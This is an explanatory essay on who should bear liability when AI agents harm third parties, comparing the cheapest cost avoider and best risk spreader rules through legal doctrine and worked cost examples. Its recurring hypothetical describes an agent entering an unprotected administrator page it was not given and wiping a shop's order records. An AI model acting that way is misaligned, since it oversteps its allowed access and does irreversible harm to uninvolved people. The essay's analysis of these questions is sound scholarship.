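# Who should pay for harm done by AI agents: the cheapest cost avoider or the best risk spreader

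## Who is involved when an AI agent causes harm, and the two rules for who pays

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal, such as buying goods, sending messages or running code, with little human direction at each step. Sometimes those actions harm people who had nothing to do with the agent. Under tort law, which governs when victims can recover losses from whoever caused them, a court can either leave the loss with the victim or make one of the people or businesses behind the agent pay for it.

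Scholars of accident law have two main ideas about who should pay for a loss. One is to charge the cheapest cost avoider, the party that could prevent that kind of accident, or decide whether it is worth preventing, at the lowest cost. The other is to charge the best risk spreader, the party that can spread a loss among many people at the lowest cost, through prices or insurance. The usual starting point for both ideas is *The Costs of Accidents*, a 1970 book by Guido Calabresi, an American law professor who later became a judge.

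The choice bears on AI safety because a firm that expects to pay for its agents' accidents has a reason to prevent them. One way is alignment investment, which is spending on training, testing and monitoring that makes an agent less likely to act against its instructions or harm others. A rule that makes someone with no influence over the agent pay might compensate victims but leave the agent as dangerous as before.

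### The four parties

The developer is the firm that trains and supplies the model. The deployer is the business that puts the agent into use and decides what it can access. The user gives the agent its instructions, and may work for the deployer or be its customer. In the cases that matter most here, the victim has no contract with any of them.

Suppose a marketing firm uses an agent to collect prices from the web. An employee tells it to finish by noon. The agent comes across an unprotected administrator's page on the site of a small online shop, runs its scripts there, and wipes the shop's order records. Everyone in this story could have done something. The developer could have trained the agent to stay out of systems that nobody had opened to it, and the marketing firm could have restricted it to public pages. The employee could have looked at what it was doing, and the shop could have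 set a password. (One company can also fill two roles: a developer that runs its own agent is the deployer too.)

The agent itself cannot pay, because it owns nothing and is not a legal person that anyone can sue. People still blame it, however. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 199 Americans acted as mock jurors in accidents involving generative AI, and 36% of them put some of the fault on the AI system. The researchers then explained that the system could not bear fault and asked participants to divide the fault again among the victim, the deployer and the user. In 27% to 73% of these cases, depending on how one counts, some of the blame moved to the user or the victim instead of the deployer. That range is too wide to show how common the shift is, but the result suggests that blame removed from an AI system won't automatically shift to the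 company that deployed it.

Agents also make the chain harder to supervise than a chatbot does. *Operational Agency* (2026) describes commercial coding tools in which one instruction from a user starts a team of sub-agents that act without the user confirming each step. The user, though closest to the accident, may see very little of it. Harm to outsiders is a newer concern, since a chat usually involves only the user and the company supplying the model. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that work on aligning models had until then concentrated on that relationship and not on third parties.

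### Negligence, strict liability and insurance

Deciding who pays is separate from deciding what a victim must prove before that party owes anything. The law has two basic standards for what the victim must prove.

Under negligence, a party pays only for harm caused by its failure to take reasonable care. The marketing firm would owe the shop nothing if it had restricted the agent as a careful firm would and the agent had bypassed the restriction. Under strict liability, a party pays for harm it causes whether or not it took reasonable care. For example, a demolition company pays for the windows its explosives break even if it followed every precaution. Negligence is the usual standard, and courts keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities such as blasting (Shavell 2005, *Liability for Accidents*).

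A victim has to prove more under negligence. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a victim in the UK must show that the other party owed a duty of care, breached it, and caused harm and loss. The duty covers only injuries that the other party could reasonably foresee. This is hard to apply to agents, because an agent may make hundreds of decisions after a single prompt, and its user may have no idea what most of them will be. The difficulty should shrink as people learn how agents go wrong. If everyone knows that agents sometimes leave security holes in the code they write, a user who never checks the code can hardly claim that a hole was unforeseeable.

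Whoever is liable will often buy insurance, which can create moral hazard, meaning that the insured takes less care because someone else bears the loss. A firm whose insurer pays for every accident has less reason to read its agent's activity logs. In Shavell's analysis, if the insurer can observe how careful a firm is and set the premium to match, even a fully insured firm takes the right amount of care, because carelessness immediately raises its premium. If the insurer can't observe care, firms generally end up with partial cover, and the share of the risk they keep gives them some reason to be careful.

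Insurers can also set a firm's premium by its own accident record, which is called experience rating. A roofing company with fewer injuries than other roofers might pay $80,000 where its class average is $100,000. NCCI's *ABCs of Experience Rating*, a guide from the organisation that calculates these adjustments for workplace injury insurance in most American states, contrasts this with a flat rate for every firm in the same trade. NCCI usually compares three years of a firm's record with the records of similar firms. Ten accidents costing $5,000 each count for more than one costing $50,000, because the number of accidents predicts future losses better than the cost of any single one. A small firm's record counts for less than a large firm's, because one bad accident could cost more than the small firm pays in years of premiums.

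### Three costs of accidents

Before Calabresi, lawyers writing about accidents mostly asked how best to compensate victims. He asked what a society should do about accidents in general, and answered that it should keep their total cost down, within the limits of fairness. *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents* (Coleman, 2005) briefly describes the three kinds of cost involved.

Primary costs are the harm from accidents plus the expense of preventing them. A society can spend too little on prevention, but it can also spend too much. If it takes $1 million to stop a $1,000 loss, it is better to let the loss happen. Secondary costs come from how a loss is divided among people. Taking $500,000 from one shopkeeper may close the shop, while taking $5 from each of 100,000 people raises the same sum without ruining anyone. Tertiary costs are the costs of running the system, such as lawyers, courts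 and the time of everyone involved. Shavell cites estimates that every dollar a victim receives through the liability system costs a dollar or more to deliver.

The cheapest cost avoider rule is meant to reduce primary costs, and the best risk spreader rule secondary costs. Tertiary costs limit both rules, because a long inquiry into who should ideally pay can use up whatever the right answer would save. Calabresi thought his approach would reduce tertiary costs too, since a court would only have to decide who was best placed to weigh the cost of accidents against the cost of avoiding them, without doing the weighing itself.

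The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner objects to counting secondary costs, arguing that they are partly just transfers. When an insurer replaces an injured person's wages, money changes hands but society is no poorer, and the real cost is the overhead on the policy. Posner (2005), in *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents*, adds that prevention reduces secondary costs too, because an accident that never happens leaves no loss to spread. Both points seem right, but a shopkeeper with no insurance is still worse off bearing the whole loss than many people would be sharing it. In Shavell's model, the case for using liability to spread risk largely disappears once victims and injurers can both buy insurance on fair terms. So the strength of the risk spreader rule probably depends on whether outsiders can and do insure themselves against what other people's agents might do.

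Both rules can put the cost on the same party. *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, by Pardolesi and Tassone, describes a case decided by a court in Venice in 2003, in which a girl was severely injured when she fell against a glass wall in her school gym. The school fitted unbreakable glass only after the accident. The judge made the education authorities pay because they were best placed to control the risk, and added that they could also spread the cost through the price of the service or through insurance. With an AI agent, the two rules may put the cost on different parties. The business that could most cheaply have restricted the agent might be a small firm with few customers, while the developer has millions of customers to spread the cost across but doesn't know what access the firm gave the agent.

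The best-known legal form of the risk spreader idea is enterprise liability, the principle that a business pays for the accidents its activity causes because it profits from the activity and can spread the loss. But the party that profits may not be the one that can best spread the loss. A three-person trading firm might make a large profit from an agent and have almost no customers over whom to spread a loss. A developer might lose money every year and still be able to add a few dollars to millions of subscriptions. The victim's own insurer may be better at spreading the loss than either of them, yet it earns nothing from the agent. The phrase "risk distribution" is also ambiguous. Geistfeld (2024) recalls in *Risk Distribution and the Law of Torts* that Calabresi found it could refer to the use of resources, the spreading of losses or a fair distribution of them.

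### Why the rule matters at all: Coase's argument

The economist Ronald Coase argued that, under ideal conditions, who pays for harm does not affect how careful anyone is. Calabresi was writing his first article on the subject at about the same time, and finished it without knowing of Coase's work.

Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, imagines a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbouring farm and eat the crops. Two steers destroy $3 worth of crops a year and three destroy $6 worth, so the third steer does $3 of damage. If the rancher is liable, the rancher will keep the third steer only if it brings in more than the extra $3 owed to the farmer. If the rancher is not liable, the farmer would pay up to $3 to have the rancher keep only two steers. Keeping the third means giving up that payment, so it still costs the rancher $3. The herd ends up the same size under either rule,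 and the law changes only who ends up richer. The same reasoning applies to precautions, so if a fence is the cheapest way to deal with the damage, somebody will pay for one under either rule.

This works only if bargaining is free, and Coase was clear that it isn't. The parties have to find each other, say what they want, negotiate, write a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. If this costs more than they would gain from a bargain, they don't make one, and the legal rule decides the outcome. Coase thought the problem was especially serious for harms like factory smoke, which affect many people at once.

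An outsider is in a worse position to bargain with an AI developer than the factory's neighbours are with the factory, because the neighbours can at least see the chimney. The online shop doesn't know before the accident that the marketing firm exists, let alone which company's model it uses. The developer would have to strike a deal with almost everyone whose systems its agents might touch. Even if the shop and the developer agreed on safer training, the shop couldn't check that the developer had done it. So if the law leaves the loss with the shop, nobody will offer to pay the developer for a safer agent.

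Bargaining is much easier inside the chain. The developer and the deployer already have a contract and can settle in advance who covers which losses, which is why Nguyen and colleagues left the split between them out of their experiment. Customers can also put pressure on a supplier. Shavell notes that they pay less for a product they know to be risky, which reduces the need for liability when they are the ones at risk. But they have no reason to pay less for a product that endangers strangers unless the law makes them pay for the strangers' losses.

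So moving a loss from the victim to someone in the chain probably matters more for safety than choosing who in the chain pays. That choice still matters where contracts work badly, for instance where a deployer can't tell a safe model from an unsafe one, or where the party that agreed to pay has no money. In 2026 legislators were still arguing over how to divide the cost between developers and deployers.

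### A thousand businesses and one agent

To compare the two rules, suppose a thousand businesses use the same agent, and each has a 2% chance per year that the agent will cause an outsider a $500,000 loss. The expected harm is 0.02 × $500,000 = $10,000 a year for each business. For all of them together, the expected total is about twenty accidents and $10 million in harm a year.

If the law leaves victims to bear their own losses, about twenty outsiders a year lose $500,000 each. If the deployers pay, about twenty businesses in a typical year face a bill of $500,000 each, which some may not survive, and the other 980 or so pay nothing. If the developer pays, it can expect a bill of around $10 million a year, which it could cover by charging each business an extra $10,000 a year.

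An insurer could collect about the same $10,000 from each deployer, but would struggle to tell careful deployers from careless ones. If each had a 2% risk of an accident per year, 94% of them would have no accident in a three-year rating period, so the insurer would learn very little about any one deployer from a clean record.

The example leaves out the information we most need to apply the cheapest cost avoider rule, which is who could reduce the 2% and how much that would cost them.

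## The cheapest cost avoider and the incentive to take care

To find the cheapest cost avoider, a court would list everyone who could have made the accident less likely and estimate what each one's precautions would have cost. It would then add the cost of the harm that would still happen and compare the totals. The remaining harm has to be included because a cheap precaution may prevent almost nothing.

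In the earlier example, a thousand businesses' agents cause $10 million of expected harm a year. Suppose the developer could halve the risk by spending $2 million a year on better training, and each business could halve its own risk by spending $4,000 a year on supervising its agent. If the developer and all the businesses act, each business's risk falls from 2% to 0.5%, because each measure halves the risk the other leaves.

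| Who acts | Cost of prevention | Harm that remains | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $10 million | $10 million |
| Deployers only | $4 million | $5 million | $9 million |
| Developer and deployers | $6 million | $2.5 million | $8.5 million |
| Developer only | $2 million | $5 million | $7 million |

The cheapest option is for the developer to act alone. Once the developer has trained the model better, supervision costs $4 million and prevents only another $2.5 million of harm. Supervision would be worth buying if it were the only measure available, since it would then prevent $5 million of harm. Having everyone act is the safest option, but it costs $1.5 million a year more than having the developer act alone.

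The developer is the cheapest cost avoider here because it pays for training once and every customer benefits, while each business pays for its own supervision. This result depends on how many customers there are. If only 300 businesses used the agent, supervision would cost them $1.2 million in total, less than the training, and the deployers would be the cheapest cost avoiders. The two measures cost the same at 500 businesses. So the party that should pay could be the developer for a popular model and the customers for an obscure one, even if the training and the supervision were identical.

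### The Hand formula

Courts already compare costs like these in negligence cases. The best-known method comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), in which the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered the sinking of a barge in New York harbour. In January 1944 two men from a tug adjusted the lines holding a row of barges to a pier, and the row soon broke loose. One barge, the Anna C, drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but its attendant had left the evening before and nobody noticed the leak.

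The companies responsible for the tug were at fault, but they argued that the barge's owner was too. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it did (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Omitting a precaution is careless if B < PL. The court decided that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours and therefore had to bear a third of the damage from the sinking. The owner still recovered in full for the collision, which an attendant could not have prevented.

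Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it. *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* explains that P must therefore be the amount by which the precaution reduces the probability of harm. Suppose that supervising an agent lowers the yearly risk from 2% to 1% if the developer hasn't improved its training. PL is then 0.01 × $500,000 = $5,000, which is more than the $4,000 cost of supervision, so a deployer that doesn't supervise is negligent. If the developer has improved its training, supervision lowers the risk only from 1% to 0.5%. PL is then $2,500, and a deployer that doesn't supervise isn't negligent. A deployer therefore needs to know how well the developer trained the model to tell whether the law requires supervision.

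A court using Hand's formula can also find more parties at fault than should have taken precautions. If nobody takes any, the developer and the deployers all fail the test, even though only the developer should have spent money on precautions.

Applying the formula to the developer means comparing one firm's $2 million with losses that would fall on about ten strangers a year. Atiq (2026) points out in *The Disaggregated Hand Formula* that lawyers rarely explain why they should add up different people's burdens and losses, when there are other ways to compare their interests.

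Jurors don't quite follow the formula either. In *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs*, Jaeger (2025) gave 1,046 people short accident cases that stated B, P and L in plain language. They judged defendants more harshly when B was less than PL, as the formula predicts. But a high PL, and especially a high P, counted against defendants even when the precaution would have cost more than it saved. If real juries behave the same way, they may be easier on a developer whose agents very rarely cause an enormous loss than on one whose agents often cause small losses, even if PL is the same for both. That would weaken the incentive to prevent rare, severe accidents.

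### Who is best placed to weigh the costs

To apply the Hand formula to an AI developer, a court would need to know how much a training method costs and how much it reduces the risk, for a model that only the developer fully understands. Calabresi and the law professor Jon Hirschoff (1972) proposed a way around this kind of problem in *Hacia un test para determinar la responsabilidad objetiva*, the Spanish translation of *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*. They begin by reversing the Hand formula, so that the injurer would pay for every accident except those that the victim could have prevented for less than the accident cost.

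If everyone had perfect foresight, people would prevent the same accidents under either rule. The only difference would be that victims pay for accidents that aren't worth preventing under Hand's rule, while injurers pay for them under the reversed rule. In the example, those accidents cause the $5 million of harm that remains after the developer improves its training.

Since nobody has perfect foresight, Calabresi and Hirschoff wanted a rule that required courts to know less. As in Calabresi's earlier approach, the court would identify the party best able to weigh the costs of accidents against the costs of avoiding them and to act on the result. That party would pay for the harm whether or not it had been careless, which gives it a reason to weigh those costs well. In the example of the thousand businesses, the court wouldn't need to discover the $2 million or the $4,000. It would ask who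 could see how often the agents went wrong, find out what better training would cost, and carry it out. For training, at least, that is fairly clearly the developer.

One of their examples is a medicine that makes one user in a million lose a leg. Warning patients does little good if they can't tell who is at risk and have no substitute. The manufacturer may not be able to make the existing drug safer, but it can compare the cost of the injuries with that of research into a safer drug or a test that identifies the patients at risk. So the manufacturer should pay. The answer might change if such a test existed and patients could easily switch to something else. If a developer warns a business that the agent it is using occasionally breaks into other people's systems, the business is in much the same position as the patient, unless it can restrict the agent or choose a safer one.

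Under Calabresi and Hirschoff's test, one party may also have to pay for an accident that another party's carelessness caused. An employer may be better placed than a careless worker to judge whether to replace a dangerous machine, because the employer knows that workers are sometimes careless and can look for a machine that is harder to misuse. By the same reasoning, a developer that knows many users approve whatever an agent proposes may be better placed than those users to deal with that habit.

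The article also covers accidents in which a product injures an outsider. Calabresi and Hirschoff would generally let the victim sue either the manufacturer or the user if both are better placed than the victim to weigh the risk. A defendant that wasn't the cheapest cost avoider could then recover the money from the party that was. The online shop could sue the marketing firm without first working out whether the developer was responsible. Calabresi and Hirschoff would make an exception where the right defendant was obvious and a second claim would be expensive.

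A warning to the user would not normally protect the manufacturer from the outsider either. It would do so only if it clearly settled the matter between manufacturer and user, and the victim knew enough after the accident to pick the right defendant. A clause in a developer's terms of use requiring businesses to keep agents out of other people's systems would probably fail the second condition, because the shop has never seen those terms.

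The test has two weaknesses that seem important for AI agents. First, as Calabresi and Hirschoff accept, the party best placed to weigh the costs may not be the party best placed to act. A developer might have the best data on how agents fail but no say over what access a business gives them, and a court would then still have to compare the developer's advantages with the business's. Second, courts must decide how general to make their answer. They have mostly settled on a general rule that blasters pay for the harm they cause, but they let a product manufacturer argue in each case that the user was better placed. A general rule that developers always pay would cost little to administer, but it would charge the wrong party for the agent with only 300 customers.

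### Care and the amount of activity

Anyone who runs a risky activity chooses how careful to be and how much of the activity to do, which economists call the activity level. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, showed that the choice between strict liability and negligence affects the activity level even when both lead to the right amount of care.

He began with accidents that only the injurer can influence. Under negligence, careful drivers pay nothing for the pedestrians they still injure, so they may drive on a whim without considering that harm. Businesses pass the effect on through prices. If a careful taxi company owes nothing for its remaining accidents, its fares don't include the cost of those accidents, and passengers take too many rides. Under strict liability, the fares include that cost and passengers take the right number.

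Suppose the developer has improved its training, but each agent still causes $5,000 of expected harm a year. Under a negligence rule, nobody in the chain owes anything for that harm. A business that gains $3,000 a year from an agent, after paying for it, will keep using it, and society loses $2,000 a year. If the developer is strictly liable and adds $5,000 a year to the price, the business will stop using the agent.

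Courts could in principle treat too much activity as carelessness, but they would then have to decide how many miles a person should drive or how many agents a company should run, and Shavell doubted they could know enough to do that.

The same problem arises with anything else that courts leave out of the standard of care. Shavell's example is research into safety technology. A court can check whether a developer ran the safety tests that other developers run, but it would struggle to judge whether the developer should have spent another $50 million looking for a better way to train agents. A developer that already meets the negligence standard wouldn't reduce its liability by doing that research, whereas under strict liability it would save the cost of every accident the research prevented. This may be the most important difference between the two standards for alignment investment, because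 much of that investment has to go toward finding methods that don't exist yet.

Accidents that victims can influence too are harder, because the rule also has to give victims the right incentives. Shavell proved that no liability rule can get both sides' activity levels right. Let *l* be the expected loss per unit of the injurer's and the victim's activity, and let *q* be the part of it that the injurer expects to pay. The injurer chooses the right activity level only if it bears the whole loss, so *q* must equal *l*. The victim also chooses the right level only if the victim bears the whole loss, so *q* must be zero. Both can't be true when there is any loss at all. (Shavell noted that a tax on the injurer's activity, on top of negligence, could solve this.)

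So lawmakers have to choose whose activity to limit. Under negligence, drivers drive too much. Under strict liability with a defence of contributory negligence, where careless victims recover nothing, drivers would drive the right amount, but pedestrians would walk too much. Shavell used this to explain why the law applies strict liability to explosives and wild animals, where the injurer is doing something unusual and the victims are doing ordinary things.

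This reasoning favours strict liability for harm by agents, because the online shop was only running a website. The argument will weaken if running an agent becomes as ordinary as running a website.

### When the developer and the deployers should both act

Now suppose that better tools cut the price of supervision from $4,000 to $1,000 per business, or $1 million in all. The total is still $7 million if only the developer acts, but it is $6 million if only the deployers act. The total is now lowest if they all act, at $5.5 million, with $3 million spent on prevention and $2.5 million of harm remaining.

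*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Schäfer and Schönenberger, 1998), an encyclopedia entry with the same title as Shavell's article, limits the cheapest cost avoider rule to accidents that either party could prevent alone. When both need to take care, making one party pay for all the harm removes the other's reason to be careful. If the developer pays, it improves its training, but no deployer has a reason to spend $1,000 on supervision, and the total cost is $7 million. If the deployers pay, they supervise, but the developer doesn't improve its training, and the total cost is $6 million.

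Splitting the losses equally doesn't help here. A business that bears half of its losses saves at least $1,250 a year by supervising, so it supervises. Better training would then prevent another $2.5 million of harm, but the developer would spend $2 million and save only half of that harm, $1.25 million. So it doesn't improve the training, and the total stays at $6 million. No fixed split works, because for both to act, the developer would have to bear at least 80% of the losses and the deployers at least 40%. Schäfer and Schönenberger describe the general problem that a party bearing a fixed share of the losses gets only that share of the benefit of its own care.

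A rule modelled on contributory negligence can fix this, even though the deployer isn't the victim. The law could make the developer pay the victim and let it recover the money from any deployer that failed to supervise. Once the developer has improved its training, a business would face an expected bill of $5,000 a year if it skipped supervision, so it spends the $1,000 to supervise. The developer expects to pay for the accidents that remain, so it spends $2 million to cut that bill from $5 million to $2.5 million. The total falls to $5.5 million.

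A drawback of this solution is that a court has to decide how much supervision is enough, which brings back much of the weighing that Calabresi and Hirschoff wanted to avoid. If the court mistakenly requires supervision that really costs $4,000, businesses will supervise, because $4,000 is still less than $5,000, and the total cost will rise from $7 million to $8.5 million.

Calabresi and Hirschoff give a simpler example of the defence failing. An injurer could prevent a $100 accident for $5, and the victim could prevent it for $50. If a careless victim recovers nothing, the injurer can leave prevention to the victim, which wastes $45. They conclude that the defence should apply only where the victim can prevent the accident more cheaply.

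Contracts between the developer and the deployers could have the same effect. If the developer is liable and has improved its training, each deployer that supervises spends $1,000 a year and saves the developer $2,500. The developer could take $1,500 off the price for deployers that supervise, and both sides would gain. If the deployers are liable and already supervise, better training saves each of them $2,500 and costs the developer $2,000 per deployer, so both sides could gain if the deployers paid the developer to improve it.

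Either bargain works only if each side can check what it is paying for. A developer can probably see how a business uses its agent better than the business can see how the developer trained it. This is some reason to make the developer liable and let it bargain with the business for supervision.

The parties may also not know in advance which of them a court will hold liable. *Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) studies accidents that either of two parties could prevent, when neither knows the other's cost of prevention. A court can identify the party with the lower cost after the accident, but by then neither party can change how much care it took. Each party's care reduces the other's expected liability as well as its own, so both spend too little on care.

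In the original example, with supervision at $4,000, suppose everyone thinks there is a 30% chance that a court will make the developer pay and a 70% chance that it will make the deployers pay. Better training would cost the developer $2 million and save it an expected $1.5 million. Supervision would cost each deployer $4,000 and save it an expected $3,500. So the developer doesn't improve training, the deployers don't supervise, and the total cost is $10 million. Even a rule that always made the deployers pay, which is the wrong choice here, would reduce the total to $9 million.

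Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa prefer fines because a regulator can fine someone for skipping a precaution even if no accident follows. They recognise that this assumes an ideal regulator. Their examples mostly involve strangers with no time to talk, such as a diver and a swimmer in the same pool, so the problem should be smaller between a developer and a deployer, which already have a contract.

### The person nearest the accident

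Segal (2026), in *The Cheapest Cost Avoider is Dead*, argues that AI has undermined the whole approach. In older kinds of accident, the party that could best prevent the harm was often also the party that could best judge whether prevention was worth the cost. When an AI system is involved, the most visible person, often a doctor, a driver or a loan officer, looks like the cheapest cost avoider but has no real control over the system's risks.

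The employee who told the marketing firm's agent to finish by noon, for example, was already at the desk and could have watched it work. But checking every step takes time, and may use up most of what the firm saves by having an agent. The employee also sees only one of the thousand businesses' agents, and so has little chance of learning which unusual actions lead to accidents.

Segal would put liability on the "Best Algorithmic Risk Governor", the party best able to observe, evaluate and manage the risks of the system as a whole. His indicators include control over the training data, model architecture and monitoring, and the ability to see risks across everyone the system affects.

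This is a good objection to a court that simply picks the last person who could have stopped the accident. It is much weaker against Calabresi and Hirschoff, whose framework Segal builds on, because their test already requires a court to ask who can best weigh the risk and act on it. They also insisted that courts be realistic about this, and criticised earlier judges for deciding that people had accepted a risk when they had no real knowledge of it or no alternative. A court that took realistic account of the demands on the employee's attention would often reach Segal's answer by applying their test as it stands.

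Segal's approach may make the opposite mistake and put too much liability on the developer. The developer usually controls the training data and architecture, and sees far more agents at work than any one customer does. But the marketing firm decided how much of the web its agent could reach, and could have limited that cheaply. If supervision costs $1,000 per business, putting all the liability on the developer makes the total $7 million instead of $5.5 million, unless the developer can use contracts to get its customers to supervise.

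## The best risk spreader and the case for charging whoever profits

The best risk spreader rule starts from the fact that the burden of a $500,000 loss depends on who bears it. The sum of prevention costs and remaining harm doesn't reflect this difference.

### Three meanings of risk distribution

Leading scholars of the 1950s thought the main question in accident law was whether to base liability on fault or on spreading losses widely. Calabresi replied in 1961 with *Some Thoughts on Risk Distribution and the Law of Torts*, arguing that "risk distribution" had at least three meanings and that they could lead to different rules.

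Risk spreading can mean placing the cost of accidents on the activity that causes them, so that the activity's price includes that cost. It can also mean dividing losses among as many people as possible, or placing them on whoever can best afford them, which lawyers call the deep pocket approach.

Suppose a three-person trading firm's agent corrupts the records of a large bank. If the activity that caused the harm has to bear the loss, the firm or the developer of its agent pays. Spreading the loss widely could mean charging the developer or leaving the loss with the bank, since both have millions of customers. A deep pocket rule would probably leave the loss with the bank, and the trading firm would then have no reason to supervise its agent. Enterprise liability relies mostly on charging the activity and spreading the loss, although a business often has a deep pocket as well.

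### What pooling is worth

Suppose one of the thousand businesses that use the same agent is worth $1 million, and the law makes it pay for the harm its agent does. Each year it has a 2% chance of losing $500,000, so its expected loss is $10,000 a year. To estimate what its owner would pay to get rid of that risk, economists often assume logarithmic utility, which means that every doubling of wealth adds the same amount to a person's well-being, so losing half of one's wealth hurts as much as doubling it would help.

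A 2% chance of losing half the business's value lowers the owner's expected utility by 0.02 × ln 2 = 0.01386. A certain loss of about $13,770 would lower it equally, so the owner would pay up to that much to avoid an expected loss of $10,000. The extra $3,770 is the cost of bearing the risk alone.

Now suppose the thousand businesses share their losses equally, and an accident at one makes an accident at another no more likely. In about 19 years out of 20, the group will have between 11 and 29 accidents, so each business will pay between $5,500 and $14,500. The extra cost of bearing the risk falls from $3,770 to about $2.50 per business.

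A developer that pays for every accident and adds $10,000 to its price pools the risk in this way without any agreement among its customers. Insurers can do it too, but they charge for it. Franzoni (2024), in *Efficient liability law with costly insurance*, puts administrative costs at 30–40% of the premium in most insurance markets. At 30%, full cover for the business would cost about $14,290, which is more than the owner would pay to avoid the risk. The owner would do best to insure only about $196,000 of the $500,000.

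### When every copy fails at once

All thousand agents run the same model, so their accidents may not be independent. Suppose the 2% is instead the chance that a flaw causes every agent to have an accident in the same year. The expected loss is still $10 million a year, but the group now loses nothing in most years and $500 million in a bad one. Each business's share of that $500 million is $500,000, the same as it would have lost alone, so pooling within the group doesn't reduce any business's risk.

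*Correlated Accidents* (Franzoni 2016) gives the variance of a group's total loss as *V* × *n* × [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*], where *V* is the variance of one loss, *n* is the number of potential losses and *ρ* is the average correlation between them. If *n* members share the total equally, the variance of each share is *V* × [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]/*n*. With no correlation, this is *V*/*n*, which shrinks as the group grows, but with positive correlation it never falls below *ρV*, however many customers the developer has.

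Even a small chance of a common failure greatly increases the extra cost that remains after pooling. If a tenth of each business's 2% risk comes from a flaw that would make every copy fail at once, that cost is about $375 per business instead of $2.50.

Franzoni's examples are a mouse in a soft drink bottle and a faulty ignition switch in General Motors cars. The mouse affected only one customer, while the switch, which could turn off a moving car and stop its airbags from working, affected whole product lines. GM acknowledged 124 deaths and faced 4,400 claims by the end of 2015. A flaw in a trained model is more like the switch because it can affect many users.

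Franzoni concludes that positively correlated harms favour negligence. Under negligence, if the injurer takes reasonable care, each victim bears only their own loss, while under strict liability a single firm bears all of them. This is a serious objection to making a developer strictly liable, but a company with many shareholders already spreads its losses among them, so it may mind the risk less than the victims do. Franzoni also assumes that courts can set the right standard of care, which would be hard for AI training.

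Spreading the cost of a common failure requires people outside the group to share it, such as the developer's shareholders or a large insurer. (Whether they would have enough money is a separate problem.)

### From a broken bottle to enterprise liability

The legal argument for charging the enterprise is older than Calabresi's article. In the California Supreme Court's *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co* (1944), Gladys Escola, a waitress, was putting bottles into a restaurant refrigerator when one broke in her hand and cut it deeply. Another employee threw the pieces away, and Escola couldn't identify anything the bottling company had done wrong.

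The majority let her win under negligence, using the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). It allows a jury to infer carelessness if the defendant controlled whatever caused the injury and such accidents don't normally happen without carelessness. An engineer had testified that the glass manufacturer's tests for hidden flaws were nearly infallible, which weakened the bottler's defense because it suggested that reasonable testing would have found any defect.

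Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result but wanted to drop the requirement of negligence. He would have made manufacturers pay whenever a defect in a product they marketed injured someone, provided they knew people would use it without inspecting it. One reason was that manufacturers, unlike the public, can anticipate some hazards and stop others from recurring. Another was that an injury may overwhelm the victim, but the manufacturer can insure the risk and spread it "among the public as a cost of doing business."

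Traynor also pointed out that an injured person can hardly dispute a manufacturer's evidence about its own factory. An online shop trying to find a fault in how a developer trained its AI would have the same difficulty.

Chamallas and Finley (2020), in *Commentary on Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co. of Fresno*, note that lawyers often trace strict liability for products to Traynor's opinion in *Escola*. The idea began to influence courts in 1960. Rabin (1996), in *Some Thoughts on the Ideology of Enterprise Liability*, describes the idea as combining the claims that an enterprise can spread losses better than its victims can and that it can usually respond better to incentives for safety.

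Some courts relied almost entirely on risk spreading. In 1973 eighteen railway wagons full of bombs exploded in a yard in Roseville, California. The railway argued that it shouldn't be strictly liable, because the government had required it to accept the cargo. A federal court rejected this argument because the railway could pass the loss on to the public whether or not it had chosen to carry the bombs. On that reasoning, a developer could be liable for an agent even if the developer had no control over who used it or how.

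But the ability to spread losses can't explain which defendants courts choose. In 1976 the California Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist had a duty to warn a person whom a patient had threatened to kill. Rabin points out that a dentist or bartender who heard the same threat could also spread the loss better than the victim, yet no court had extended the duty to them. He thinks the difference is that therapists work with disturbed patients and are in a special position to reduce the danger.

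Courts later retreated from the broadest form of enterprise liability. In 1982 the New Jersey Supreme Court held asbestos manufacturers responsible for failing to warn of dangers even if nobody could have known about them at the time of sale. Rabin finds this sensible on enterprise liability grounds, because the manufacturers could spread the cost and would have reason to look for undiscovered dangers. But many people thought it unfair to blame a company for something it couldn't have known. Two years later the court confined the decision to asbestos and held a drug manufacturer responsible only for risks it should reasonably have known about. Developers of AI agents could likewise argue that it is unfair to blame them for dangerous behaviour that no test had revealed before release.

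### Whether it is fair to charge whoever profits

The claim that whoever gains from an activity should pay for its accidents doesn't depend on who can insure against them most cheaply. *What is Insurance for Tort Law?* finds that moral theorists of tort law have considered liability insurance and decided it falls outside their theories. If fairness requires a business to compensate a victim, the victim's good insurance doesn't obviously cancel the debt.

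Profit is a poor test of who should pay. The online shop suffers the same harm whether the deployer makes or loses money on its agent. The deployer's customers may also have gained through lower prices, but nobody proposes to sue them. A better version of the claim is that people who expose others to a risk for their own purposes should pay for the resulting harm.

Geistfeld explains when this should apply. Drivers expose each other to similar risks, and each gains from being allowed to drive. If they had to compensate everyone they injured, each would pay for that rule as a possible injurer and benefit from it as a possible victim. Since insuring through liability costs more than insuring against one's own injuries, they would all do better under negligence. Buyers of a product are in a similar position, because they gain from the product and pay for the seller's liability through its price.

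A person who lives beside a site where a company is blasting gets little or nothing from the explosives and imposes no similar risk on the company. Geistfeld argues that the company should compensate such a person for harm even if it was careful. The online shop seems to be in the same position as that person, unless it runs agents that expose other businesses to a similar danger.

Geistfeld adds that damages can't compensate someone killed in an accident. He therefore thinks that when risk is one-sided, the injurer should take more care than would minimise the total cost of accidents, and also pay for the injuries that still happen. For an agent that could kill outsiders, this would mean spending more on prevention than the Hand formula requires.

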